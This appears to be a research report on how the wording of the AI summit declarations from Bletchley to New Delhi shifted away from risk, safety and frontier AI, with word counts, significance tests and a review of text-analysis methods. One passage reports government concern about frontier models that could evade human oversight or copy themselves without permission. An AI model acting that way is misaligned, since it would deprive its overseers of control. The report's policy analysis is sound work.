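# What the wording of the AI summit declarations shows about governments' changing agenda, 2023 to 2026

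## Which documents did the four summits produce, and which should be compared?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At each summit, many of the governments present agreed and published a short joint text about AI, called an outcome document. None of these documents is a treaty, and they are not legally binding. But they are public and cover the same subject at intervals of six to twelve months, so readers can compare them to see whether governments came to speak less of the dangers of AI and more of its benefits, and whether they kept making the same promises.

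The four summits produced five general outcome documents, along with a larger number of annexes, chair's summaries and company pledges. How much the agenda seems to have changed depends partly on which of these a reader compares. This is one reason it is hard to judge how far the wording shows what governments want.

### The four summits

The United Kingdom hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The attending countries agreed their declaration on the opening day, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A UK Government press release (2023) counted 28 countries and the European Union (EU) behind it, including the United States and China. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, also supplies a term that recurs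 throughout the series. It identifies particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". It also includes narrow AI, meaning systems for one specific task, where its harmful capabilities reach that level. The definition therefore moves with the technology, and a model at the frontier in 2023 had left it by 2026.

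Six months later, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, a small group of leaders agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024). The next day, a larger group of ministers agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Both titles now mentioned innovation and inclusion alongside safety.

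France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, which brought participants from more than 100 countries to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. On the second day, the French presidency released the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". A week before the release, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union, where the EU's member governments meet, had asked those governments' ambassadors to approve the text as a non-binding instrument (*Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

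India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact gives 19 February as the date its participants met. Its preamble has seven themes, which the hosts called chakras, including human capital, AI in science, energy efficiency and the trustworthiness of AI systems.

| Text | Date | Length (words) | Countries | International organisations |
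|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | about 1,135 | 28 (29 since October 2024) | EU |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | about 680 | 10 | EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | about 1,770 | 27 | EU |
| Paris Statement | 11 February 2025 | about 795 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission |
| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | about 890 | 90 | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development |

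The lengths are hand counts of the English body text, excluding titles, section headings, footnotes and the lists of names at the end. A hyphenated compound counts as one word. The counts for the two Seoul texts include the signatories' names because they are part of the opening sentence. Copies of the same text can differ slightly. In the first paragraph of the Paris Statement, the Canadian prime minister's site spells out the Sustainable Development Goals (the United Nations' development targets for 2030), while the Élysée's release uses only the abbreviation. This alone makes the Canadian copy three words longer. English is also the right language for the Paris count because the French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has a note saying it is a translation from English.

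### Why the totals of signatories differ

In this report, a signatory is a government or international organisation on a text's list of supporters. The word suggests a more formal act than the lists do. They were headed "The countries represented" at Bletchley, "Signatory countries" at Paris, and "Endorsing countries/international organizations" at New Delhi. Lists can also stay open long after a summit. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

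Press reports of New Delhi give different totals because India kept adding names. Business Today, in *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, or 88 in all. Three days later the Indian news agency IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), quoted India's electronics and IT ministry as saying that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which made 91. A copy of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade shows the list between those two dates, with 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The Indian foreign ministry's copy has 92 names, with Colombia added. Global Government Forum's figure of "89 countries and the EU", in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth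 and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), fits the list of 91 without the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. None of these totals is necessarily wrong, but a total for New Delhi is of little use without its date.

At Paris the confusion is more about which kinds of body are listed. One version of the Élysée's release has 73 numbered entries. Its 58 country entries include Estonia twice and omit Cambodia, and they are followed by 15 other bodies, from UNESCO and the OECD to the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The other version has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Both are dated 11 February 2025, but the shorter is almost certainly the later, since it corrects the Estonia error. It also adds Cambodia, so the number of country entries is unchanged. The copy of the AI Action Summit's statement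 on the policy website Digital Watch still has the list of 73. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, reported 61 "countries and regional blocs", which matches neither version.

Companies and universities do not count as signatories here, so the list of 60 is the one to use. For New Delhi, the best choice is the list of 92, the longest an Indian ministry has published.

### The two texts from Seoul

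The choice of document matters most at Seoul, where the leaders' declaration is more general than the ministers' statement. The declaration has nine numbered paragraphs. It describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, supports the work of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test and study AI models) and gives its longest paragraph to initiatives elsewhere, such as those of the United Nations, the G7 and the OECD. It mentions frontier AI in only one paragraph. The ministers' statement is more than two and a half times as long, and its safety section alone, at just under 690 words, is about as long as the whole declaration. That section covers models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight or replicate themselves without permission. The ministers also plan to identify thresholds at which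 the risk from a frontier model would be severe, and aim to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

Seoul produced a leaders' text and a ministers' text one day apart, and the choice between them changes when attention to frontier AI appears to fall. If the leaders' text represents Seoul, attention drops sharply within half a year of Bletchley, and Paris looks like a continuation of that decline. In the ministers' text, frontier AI is about as prominent as it was at Bletchley, so the whole decline appears in Paris. Any claim that governments had lost interest in frontier AI by Seoul may therefore reflect the choice of document rather than a change in governments' priorities.

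Either Seoul text could reasonably be used for the comparison. The leaders' text is more senior, is titled a declaration, and is closer in length and tone to the later texts from Paris and New Delhi. But only the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU joined it. All of them also joined the ministers' statement, as did 17 other countries, including India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The ministers' group is also much closer to the Bletchley group, with 25 of the 28 countries on the original Bletchley list and only Brazil, China and Ireland missing. The drawback of the ministers' statement is that it is a working text, in which ministers sought to "focus on actionable items".

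It is safer to compare Seoul's two texts separately, and to trust a finding about Seoul only when it holds for both. If they were combined, the ministers' statement would supply 72 per cent of the words and determine most results. The table therefore has five rows for four summits.

### What a comparison of declarations leaves out

Governments agreed all five texts jointly and at a summit, and all five deal with AI as a whole. Each summit also produced papers that lack at least one of these three features.

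Some of the documents come from the host or chair alone. The Bletchley Chair's Summary is explicitly a statement by the United Kingdom as chair, so it records a British view of what the others said. The Paris counterpart is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, released by two officials, Abhishek Singh of India and Henri Verdier of France, as co-chairs of a working group. The statement is the co-chairs' own, although the group had met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations.

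The comparison also excludes documents that deal with one subject. The leaders at Seoul annexed a Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science to their declaration. This is the hardest exclusion to defend, since the leaders welcomed the statement in their own text. But it is specialised, no other declaration has an annex like it, and counting its words would almost inevitably raise the figures for safety at Seoul. At Paris, the single-subject initiatives mixed governments with other partners. *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), from the French Ministry for Ecological Transition, lists 91 partners in a coalition on the environmental effects of AI, of which only ten were countries and 37 were technology companies. Nine countries founded a platform for public interest AI, which has its own paragraph in the Paris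 Statement. The Élysée also released the AI Action Summit's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025).

Companies made their own commitments at three of the summits. The British government told Parliament that it had encouraged leading frontier AI developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. At Seoul, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the leaders "note" in their declaration but do not adopt. Global Government Forum reported that AI companies made two voluntary pledges at New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

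There are also expert reports. The same statement to Parliament describes a "State of the Science" report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as one of the results of Bletchley. An interim edition, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, was out by May 2024, and the ministers at Seoul noted its publication. Scientists wrote it, and its findings do not commit any government.

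The New Delhi summit produced the most side documents. Its declaration refers to ten voluntary texts, platforms and networks, including a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a Trusted AI Commons with technical tools and benchmarks, a network of institutions that use AI in science, and a playbook on training the workforce. In most cases the signatories "take note" of them, and a government could endorse the declaration without joining any of them.

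These omissions affect some summits more than others, which makes them a source of error. If hosts move a subject from the main text to an annex or a company pledge, the count for that subject drops even though the summit still dealt with it. At New Delhi, for example, the word "frontier" appears in the title of the company commitments but nowhere in the declaration. The title is weak evidence of what the companies pledged, and company pledges are no substitute for commitments by states. Still, the word's absence from the declaration shows only that governments left it out of their joint text, not that the summit ignored frontier AI.

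### After New Delhi

The Swiss Federal Council reported that Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced at the New Delhi summit that his country would host a future summit. It will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), counts it as the fifth in the series. No summit in the series has met since February 2026, so the New Delhi Declaration is still the latest outcome document.

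Switzerland wants the 2027 summit in Geneva to produce another joint declaration. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, told an industry forum that governments would then develop it further a year later, when the summit is due to be held in the United Arab Emirates, as Blick reported in *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the Geneva theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the priorities as prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss would rather host ministers responsible for AI than heads of government, according to *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (cash, 2026), so the Geneva text may come from ministers, like the Seoul ministerial statement, rather than from leaders, like the Seoul Declaration. Members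 of every group in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, have asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and to seek verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, in an appeal carried by Swissinfo in *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

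## How can a change of agenda be measured in a few short texts?

The five outcome documents total about 5,270 words. Dictionary counting is the simplest method and the most suitable for so small a collection. A researcher chooses a set of words in advance and counts how often they appear in each text. Anyone with the official texts can repeat the count and get the same figures. It is much harder to infer governments' priorities from those figures, or to decide how large a difference between two texts must be before it is meaningful.

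### Counting word families

The researcher decides which forms belong to each word family before counting. Otherwise, they could easily try one word after another until one showed a trend. The families for the summit texts are as follows.

| Word family | Counts as a hit | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| risk | risk, risks, risk-based | harm, misuse, threat |
| safety | safe, safer, safely, safety | safeguard, security, cybersecurity |
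| frontier | frontier | advanced, highly capable |
| innovation | innovation, innovate, innovative, pro-innovation | new, technology |
| inclusion | inclusion, inclusive, inclusivity | include, including |

The exclusions matter most when a computer does the counting. A search for "safe" also finds "safeguard", and a search for "inclu" finds every "including", which is unrelated to inclusion as a policy. Words in the title, footnotes and other parts left out of a text's length do not count as hits either. Organisers choose titles partly for publicity, and the title of the Seoul ministerial statement would add one hit each for safety, innovation and inclusion. Names in the running text do count, so "AI Safety Summits" in the Bletchley Declaration is a hit for safety.

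The last step is to divide by length. Otherwise a word that both Seoul texts used equally often would have 2.6 times as many hits in the ministers' text, simply because that text is longer. The rate removes this effect:

rate = 1,000 × occurrences ÷ words of body text

The fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, which begins "Particular safety risks arise", is a convenient example. It has 181 words in the UK Government's official text. The risk family occurs five times ("safety risks", "substantial risks", "such risks", "amplify risks" and "potential risks"), safety once and frontier twice. "Including" and "cybersecurity" each appear once, but neither counts as a match. The rates are therefore 27.6 per 1,000 words for risk, 5.5 for safety and 11.0 for frontier.

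Rates for such a short passage are unstable, since one more occurrence of any word would add 5.5 per 1,000 to its rate. Rates for whole declarations are steadier, but one more occurrence still adds 0.9 per 1,000 in the Bletchley declaration and 1.5 in the leaders' text from Seoul. If two texts differ by one or two per 1,000, the difference may be due to a single sentence.

The word list for risk also misses related words in the same paragraph, which mentions "harm" twice, "misuse" once and harm that could be "catastrophic". If drafters replaced "risks" with "harms" throughout, the rate would fall to zero even though the subject was the same. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe this as a general trade-off, in which keyword counts are trivial to replicate but usually lose some of the concept that the researcher wanted to measure.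 Researchers can guard against this by repeating the count with a wider word family that includes harm, misuse and threat. If both counts decline, a switch to synonyms is unlikely to be the reason.

### From frequent words to priorities

Treating a frequent word as a sign of a priority assumes that people write more about what matters more to them. This assumption has a long history in research on elections. According to salience theory, parties compete mainly by choosing which issues to emphasise, and much less by confronting one another directly. *How parties compete for votes*, which tested the theory on Austrian manifestos from three elections, says the theory is the framework for the Comparative Manifesto Project, one of the most widely used datasets in comparative politics. In that project, trained country experts sort short statements from party manifestos into 56 categories (*Large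 Language Model Hacking*, 2025). The share of statements in a category is then used to measure the party's interest in that issue. *A Dynamic State Space Model of Coded Political Texts* notes that researchers using such data generally take the frequency of words or categories as an indicator of politics.

The assumption is weaker for summit declarations than for manifestos. A party writes its own manifesto, but a declaration has up to 92 signatories, and its word frequencies cannot show which of them wanted a subject included and which did not object. The host's choice of theme also affects the wording. A meeting called the AI Safety Summit was likely to produce a text containing the word "safety", whatever the other participants considered most important.

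Even when a word shows attention to a subject, it may not show which side the signatories take. In the fifth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, they recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that "takes into account the risks". This counts as a mention of risk, but the sentence is at least as much an argument for light regulation. Governments can also stop mentioning a subject because they have settled it. Once they have set up safety institutes, they may see no reason to call for them again, while a disputed subject can take up several sentences of careful qualification.

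So a lower rate is good evidence that a text gives a subject less attention, but much weaker evidence that governments care less about it. It also does not show whether they have promised less. *Beyond salience and position-taking* similarly notes that studies of emphasis and position in manifestos largely overlook elements such as policy pledges. Commitments need separate coding because "we resolve to support research on frontier AI" and "we note research on frontier AI" contain the same number of hits for "frontier", although only the first is a commitment.

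### Testing the difference between two texts

Some differences between two short texts will be accidental. A simple binomial test gives a rough idea of which ones. Suppose a word occurs n times in two texts together, and the texts have L₁ and L₂ words. If both used the word at the same rate, each occurrence would fall in the first text with probability p = L₁ ÷ (L₁ + L₂). The probability that exactly k of the n occurrences fall there is then:

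P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The test adds up the probabilities of the observed split and of every other split that is no more likely. If the total is below the conventional threshold of 5 per cent, equal rates would rarely produce a split this uneven. A tutorial from DARIAH-DE, a German digital humanities network, lists the better-known chi-squared and log-likelihood tests for comparing two groups of texts. Their usual versions rely on approximations that are inaccurate for small counts, so calculating the binomial probabilities exactly is better.

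Bletchley has 1,135 words and Paris has 795, so p is about 0.59. If a hypothetical word occurred 20 times in the two texts together, equal rates would put about 12 occurrences in Bletchley and 8 in Paris. If the split were 16 to 4 instead, the word's rate would fall by almost two-thirds, from 14.1 to 5.0 per 1,000, yet the test would give a probability of 7 per cent, which just misses the threshold. The test is even weaker for rarer words. Five occurrences at Bletchley and none at Paris give a probability of 8 per cent, so a word must occur at least six times at Bletchley for its disappearance to pass the test.

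These probabilities are only a rough guide, because the test assumes that each occurrence is an independent draw, and drafters do not choose words independently. In the fourth Bletchley paragraph, "such risks" and "these potential risks" refer back to dangers already described, so one decision to include the paragraph added several occurrences at once. Stock phrases such as "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which occurs twice in the declaration, have the same effect. If the 20 occurrences in the invented example came from ten decisions, split 8 to 2, the probability would be 21 per cent instead of 7. Riesch (2025), in *Wordkrill*, describes a related difficulty in larger collections, where counts of rare words tend to follow a negative binomial distribution and so vary more than independent draws would.

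Five texts make ten pairs, and comparing each pair on five word families makes 50 possible tests. Even if nothing had changed, a 5 per cent threshold could produce two or three apparent differences by chance, so a result just under 5 per cent deserves little weight on its own. The uncertainty is about whether a difference reflects a change of agenda or ordinary variation between one drafting exercise and the next, not about the counts themselves, which cover every word of every text.

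### Methods for larger collections

Political scientists also have methods that use a text's whole vocabulary, so nobody has to choose the words in advance. Wordscores, introduced in 2003, starts from reference texts whose political positions the researcher already knows. Each word's score is the average of the reference texts' scores, weighted by how likely the word is to come from each text. If a word is twice as frequent in a text scored +1 as in one scored −1, its own score is ⅔ − ⅓, or +⅓. A new text's score is the average of its words' scores, weighted by how often each occurs.

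To apply this to the summits, a researcher would have to choose declarations to represent the two ends of the scale. Using the obvious pair, Bletchley for safety and New Delhi for its opposite, would build the expected answer into the method and leave only three texts to score.

Wordfish does not need reference texts. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, developed it to trace the positions of German parties from 1990 to 2005. The model treats the number of times word j occurs in text i as a Poisson variable, a standard model for counts, with expected value λᵢⱼ:

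log(λᵢⱼ) = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

- αᵢ is a fixed effect for the text, which mainly absorbs its length.
- ψⱼ is a fixed effect for the word, because some words are common everywhere.
- βⱼ measures how strongly the word separates texts at different positions. For a word like "the", it should be close to zero.
- θᵢ is the position of the text, the quantity of interest.

The computer estimates the values for the texts while holding those for the words constant, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the results settle. With five texts, it would have only five counts per word from which to estimate both ψⱼ and βⱼ.

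*Computers, coders, and voters* (Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues, 2015) measured how much text length matters. It compared estimated positions of 254 Danish and German manifestos with expert judgements, voters' opinions and hand-coded positions. Wordfish's rank correlations were 0.7 to 0.8 on the German manifestos, which average 10,306 words, but only 0.1 to 0.2 on the Danish ones, which average 1,232. When the researchers cut the German manifestos to Danish length by sampling words at random, roughly half of the advantage disappeared. They attribute the rest to the German manifestos' more ideologically charged language. Four of the five summit texts are shorter than the average Danish manifesto, and diplomatic language is hardly more polarised than that of a party programme. Wordscores did well in both countries, so the length of the summit texts is a smaller obstacle to using it than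 the lack of independent reference scores.

Wordfish also has trouble separating a text's position from the topics of its day. Proksch and Slapin (2009), in *How to Avoid Pitfalls in Statistical Analysis of Political Texts*, found that changes of agenda dominated the results when they analysed entire German manifestos over a long period. A change of agenda is what one wants to find in the summit texts, but Wordfish would only place them on a line. The researcher would still have to work out whether the line represented a contrast between safety and innovation, a difference in the hosts' styles, or the passage of time.

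Weighted log-odds can identify the words that distinguish one group of texts from another. The log-odds ratio compares a word's odds of occurring in the two groups, but it becomes infinite if the word is missing from one of them. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, solve this by adding prior counts, which pull extreme values towards a neutral one. Dividing the result by its standard error then keeps rare words from dominating the list. *Fightin' Words* mentions some odd results from earlier methods, such as "motorway" as a Labour word and "pornographie" as the word that best defined the German left. Weighted log-odds comes closest to being usable here because it can compare just two texts. But most words in a declaration occur only once or twice, so the choice of prior would strongly influence the ranking. The method also treats words as independent draws, as the binomial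 test does.

Topic models identify words that tend to occur in the same documents. In the most common version, latent Dirichlet allocation, each topic is a set of probabilities for words, and each document is a mixture of topics. Finding such patterns takes many documents. *Topology Analysis of International Networks Based on Debates in the United Nations* (2017), which prepared a large collection for this sort of analysis, started with 7,310 speeches and 48,968 different words. It kept 11,733 words after removing those that were too rare, including any found in fewer than five documents. The same five-document rule, applied to the five summit texts, would keep only words that occur in all of them. It would remove "frontier", which does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration.

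### Government speeches at the United Nations

Statistical methods can produce useful results from diplomatic language when there is enough text. In *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) collected 7,314 statements that governments made from 1970 to 2014 in the General Debate, held each September at the United Nations (UN) General Assembly. They used the statements to study which countries had signed agreements with the United States not to surrender American citizens to the International Criminal Court. They applied correspondence analysis, which finds the dimensions along which countries' use of words differs most, and added three of these dimensions to an existing statistical model of who signed. Countries that expressed more concern about security and terrorism were more likely to have signed. They call this an illustration and say the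 claim needs further analysis.

*Words to unite nations* (Jankin, Baturo and Dasandi, 2025) reports that the collection has since grown to more than 10,000 speeches from 202 countries. The UN Security Council transcripts in *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025) are even more extensive, with over 87 million words, more than 16,000 times as many as in the five summit texts.

The General Debate also differs in that each government gives its own speech, so researchers can compare its words with its later actions. Baturo and colleagues argue that governments face fewer outside constraints there than when they vote on resolutions, which makes the speeches a better guide to what they consider important. Even so, governments speak strategically. In 2012, President Obama said that the United States would do what it must to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. A year later, while the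 two countries were holding secret talks, he stressed that he preferred a peaceful solution. The new wording did reflect a change of policy, but nobody could have known that from the speeches alone.

### Language models and agreement between coders

Instead of relying on a word list, a researcher can ask a large language model about the meaning of a sentence. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), a study of party programmes for the 2024 European elections, uses a method called ask-and-average. The researcher asks a model many narrow questions about small pieces of text and pools the answers into one estimate. This could in principle distinguish a sentence that warns of risks from one that mentions them in passing.

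Recent models often agree well with human coders. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated seven published studies with current models. One task was to decide whether tweets were relevant to content moderation, meaning how platforms deal with users' posts. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, matched the human label for 91.1 per cent of tweets from 2021 and 84.2 per cent from 2023. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the comparison excluded tweets on which two trained research assistants had disagreed, presumably the hardest cases. The excluded tweets made up about 6 per cent of the 2021 set and 14 per cent of the 2023 set.

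Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models with people who sometimes disagreed. They took one classification task from each of 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts for each, and gave the same written instructions to 13 models and three human coders. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between coders with the amount expected by chance:

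α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the seven clearer tasks, the humans' average alpha with one another was 0.61, while every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the seven harder tasks, human agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The human coders were the three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, who had no training in the individual tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. So the models did about as well as careful beginners, and a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

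Much of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, with sharper definitions and guidance on mixed cases, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also improved, though two weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions.

The reliability check for a study of five declarations can be modest. Words should be counted twice, preferably by different methods, such as by hand and then with a script. Judgements, such as whether a sentence is a commitment, need two people working independently with the same written rules. The texts are short enough for both people to code every statement rather than a sample. They should then compare their results, clarify the rules where they disagreed, and code the texts again.

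Researchers should publish the number of disagreements as well as Krippendorff's alpha, because alpha can be misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose two people sort 20 statements into yes and no, and disagree on two. If half of all their answers are yes, alpha is 0.81. If only a tenth are yes, alpha is 0.46 with the same two disagreements.

Language models can help to find the doubtful statements. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders as on texts that did not. But a model that recognises a well-known document such as the Bletchley Declaration could draw on commentary about it as well as the text itself. Two of the tasks that Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated gave the models only the name of a party or a country, and the models answered from what they had learned in training. Removing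 names and dates would reduce this danger, but distinctive phrases could still identify the document.

Some statements will stay ambiguous under any rules. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of forcing these statements into a category. If 12 of 20 statements are clearly commitments and three could go either way, the share of commitments is between 60 and 75 per cent. Another declaration with a share of 70 per cent may not differ from the first on this measure.

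## How often do the texts speak of risk, safety and the frontier?

"Risk" and related words occur 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration and never in the New Delhi Declaration, which also doesn't contain "safety" or "frontier". "Risk" and "frontier" had almost disappeared by the Paris Statement of February 2025, but "safety" was still in that text.

The table gives the number of occurrences, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. The counts use official copies of the texts: the UK Government's copies of the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul leaders' declaration, a Japanese government website's copy of the Seoul ministerial statement, the Canadian copy of the AI Action Summit statement, and the Indian foreign ministry's copy of the AI Impact Summit declaration.

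| Text | Words | Risk | Safety | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 15 (13.2) | 8 (7.0) |
| Seoul, leaders | 682 | 4 (5.9) | 12 (17.6) | 2 (2.9) |
| Seoul, ministers | 1,771 | 22 (12.4) | 25 (14.1) | 13 (7.3) |
| Paris | 795 | 1 (1.3) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| New Delhi | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "frontier" occurs 13 times in the ministers' statement. This is the easiest figure to get wrong, because four of the occurrences are close together in paragraph 1.2. A second official copy of the Seoul texts, AI Seoul Summit (2024), on the website of Australia's industry department, also has 13.

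### Could the fall in "risk" be an accident?

The Bletchley and New Delhi texts have 2,026 words between them, and 56 per cent of those words are in the Bletchley text. At equal rates, the probability that all 18 occurrences would fall in Bletchley is:

(1,135 ÷ 2,026)¹⁸ ≈ 0.00003

The total probability is about 4 in 100,000 when it includes the even less likely splits in the other direction, with 17 or 18 of the occurrences in New Delhi.

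The figure of 4 in 100,000 overstates the certainty, because the 18 occurrences are not independent. They come from seven passages: four ordinary paragraphs, the introduction to the declaration's list of priorities, and the list's two bullet points. Counting each passage as one drafting decision raises the probability to 2 per cent. Counting the list and its introduction together as one decision leaves five, and raises it to 7 per cent. That is a very strict way to count, because the fifth paragraph alone uses the word to make five different points, from the international nature of the risks to how countries might classify them. The word's disappearance is therefore still very unlikely to be an accident.

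The drafters did not switch to synonyms either. Counting harm, misuse and threat with the risk family adds six occurrences at Bletchley (four of harm or harmful, two of misuse), two in the Seoul ministers' statement (both of misuse) and none in the other three texts. With these words included, the rates are 21.1 for Bletchley, 5.9 for the Seoul leaders' text, 13.6 for the ministers' statement, 1.3 for Paris and zero for New Delhi, a slightly steeper decline than for the risk family alone.

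The Paris and New Delhi texts do not contain the word "frontier" or any other expression for the most capable models, such as Bletchley's "highly capable general-purpose AI models". In both texts, the governments wrote about AI systems in general, and the only type of model they singled out in Paris was open models.

### When the decline began

If the leaders' declaration is used as the Seoul text, the rate for "risk" fell by almost two-thirds within seven months of Bletchley, from 15.9 to 5.9, and the rate for "frontier" fell by more than half. If the ministers' statement is used instead, the rate for "risk" fell only to 12.4 and the rate for "frontier" rose slightly, so most of the decline in "risk" and all of the decline in "frontier" came between Seoul and Paris.

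The evidence for an early decline is weaker than the rates suggest. "Risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration and 4 times in the Seoul leaders' declaration, but the test gives a probability of 8 per cent, which misses the usual threshold. For "frontier" it gives 34 per cent. The decline in "risk" is much clearer by Paris, where the word appears once. The probability is below 1 in 1,000 when Paris is compared with Bletchley, and about 0.3 per cent when it is compared with the Seoul ministers' statement, which uses the word 22 times. "Risk" had therefore become rare by February 2025 whichever Seoul text is used for comparison, but it is unclear from the texts whether the decline had started by May 2024.

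In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, Anda Bologa calls the New Delhi summit the end of a "gradual shift". Bologa writes that the Seoul summit, as part of this shift, had already moved beyond frontier laboratories to the use of AI across the economy. This account fits the Seoul leaders' declaration much better than the Seoul ministers' statement, where the word "frontier" appears more times than in any other text in the series.

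The two Seoul texts also show roughly how much a rate can vary when priorities stay the same. All the signatories of the leaders' declaration joined the ministers' statement the next day. Their concern about risk is very unlikely to have doubled overnight, yet the rate for risk is twice as high in the ministers' statement. Part of the difference may come from the 17 other countries in the ministers' group. Most of it probably comes from the type of document, since leaders tend to agree general principles and leave the details to ministers. A gap of six or seven occurrences per 1,000 words may therefore be weak evidence of a difference in governments' priorities.

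The gap between the Seoul leaders' text and the Paris text, from 5.9 to 1.3, could come from differences in drafting. The gap between the Bletchley and New Delhi texts is more than twice as large.

### Names, slogans and other meanings

Mentions of safety seem to follow a different pattern from mentions of risk, with their highest rate in the leaders' declaration. That peak is very weak evidence of the leaders' concern with safety. Four of the declaration's 12 mentions are in names: the AI Safety Summit, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the annexed statement on "AI Safety Science", and a United Nations resolution with "safe" in its title. Another five come from the summit's slogan, which joined safety to innovation and inclusivity, and one is in the stock phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The remaining two concern safety institutes and cooperation on safety research.

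Some of the words counted in the ministers' statement have nothing to do with the safety of AI. In paragraph 3.1 the ministers hope that AI will strengthen "social safety nets" and protect people from disasters and accidents. That sentence counts twice for safety and once for risk, although it presents AI as a protection rather than a danger. In paragraph 2.2 they want to protect the safety of employees. Three further occurrences are in names, one in the name of the Bletchley summit and two in the title of the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

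Excluding its use in names and in other senses, "safety" appears 14 times in the Bletchley text (a rate of 12.3), 8 times in the Seoul leaders' text (11.7), 19 times in the ministers' text (10.7), 5 times in the Paris text (6.3) and not at all in the New Delhi text. With these exclusions, the peak at Seoul disappears, and the rate is roughly stable until Paris, where it is about half the Bletchley rate. That fall could be due to chance, since the test gives a 27 per cent probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance, based on the unadjusted counts of 15 and 6. The drop from six unadjusted occurrences in Paris to none in New Delhi is less likely to be due to chance, with a probability of about 1 per cent, or 2 per cent if the name of the Bletchley summit is excluded.

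One of the five occurrences left in the Paris declaration is doubtful. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on advancing "Trust and Safety", capitalised as online platforms do when they name the departments that deal with abusive content and fraud. The sentence may simply mean that AI should be safe and deserve trust, so it stays in the count.

The count for "frontier" needs less correction. All 13 occurrences in the ministers' statement refer to the models themselves. One of the two in the leaders' declaration is part of the name of the company pledges, which the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) presents as an agreement among leading AI organisations. The other is in a paragraph where the leaders recognise that organisations developing and deploying frontier AI have a particular responsibility.

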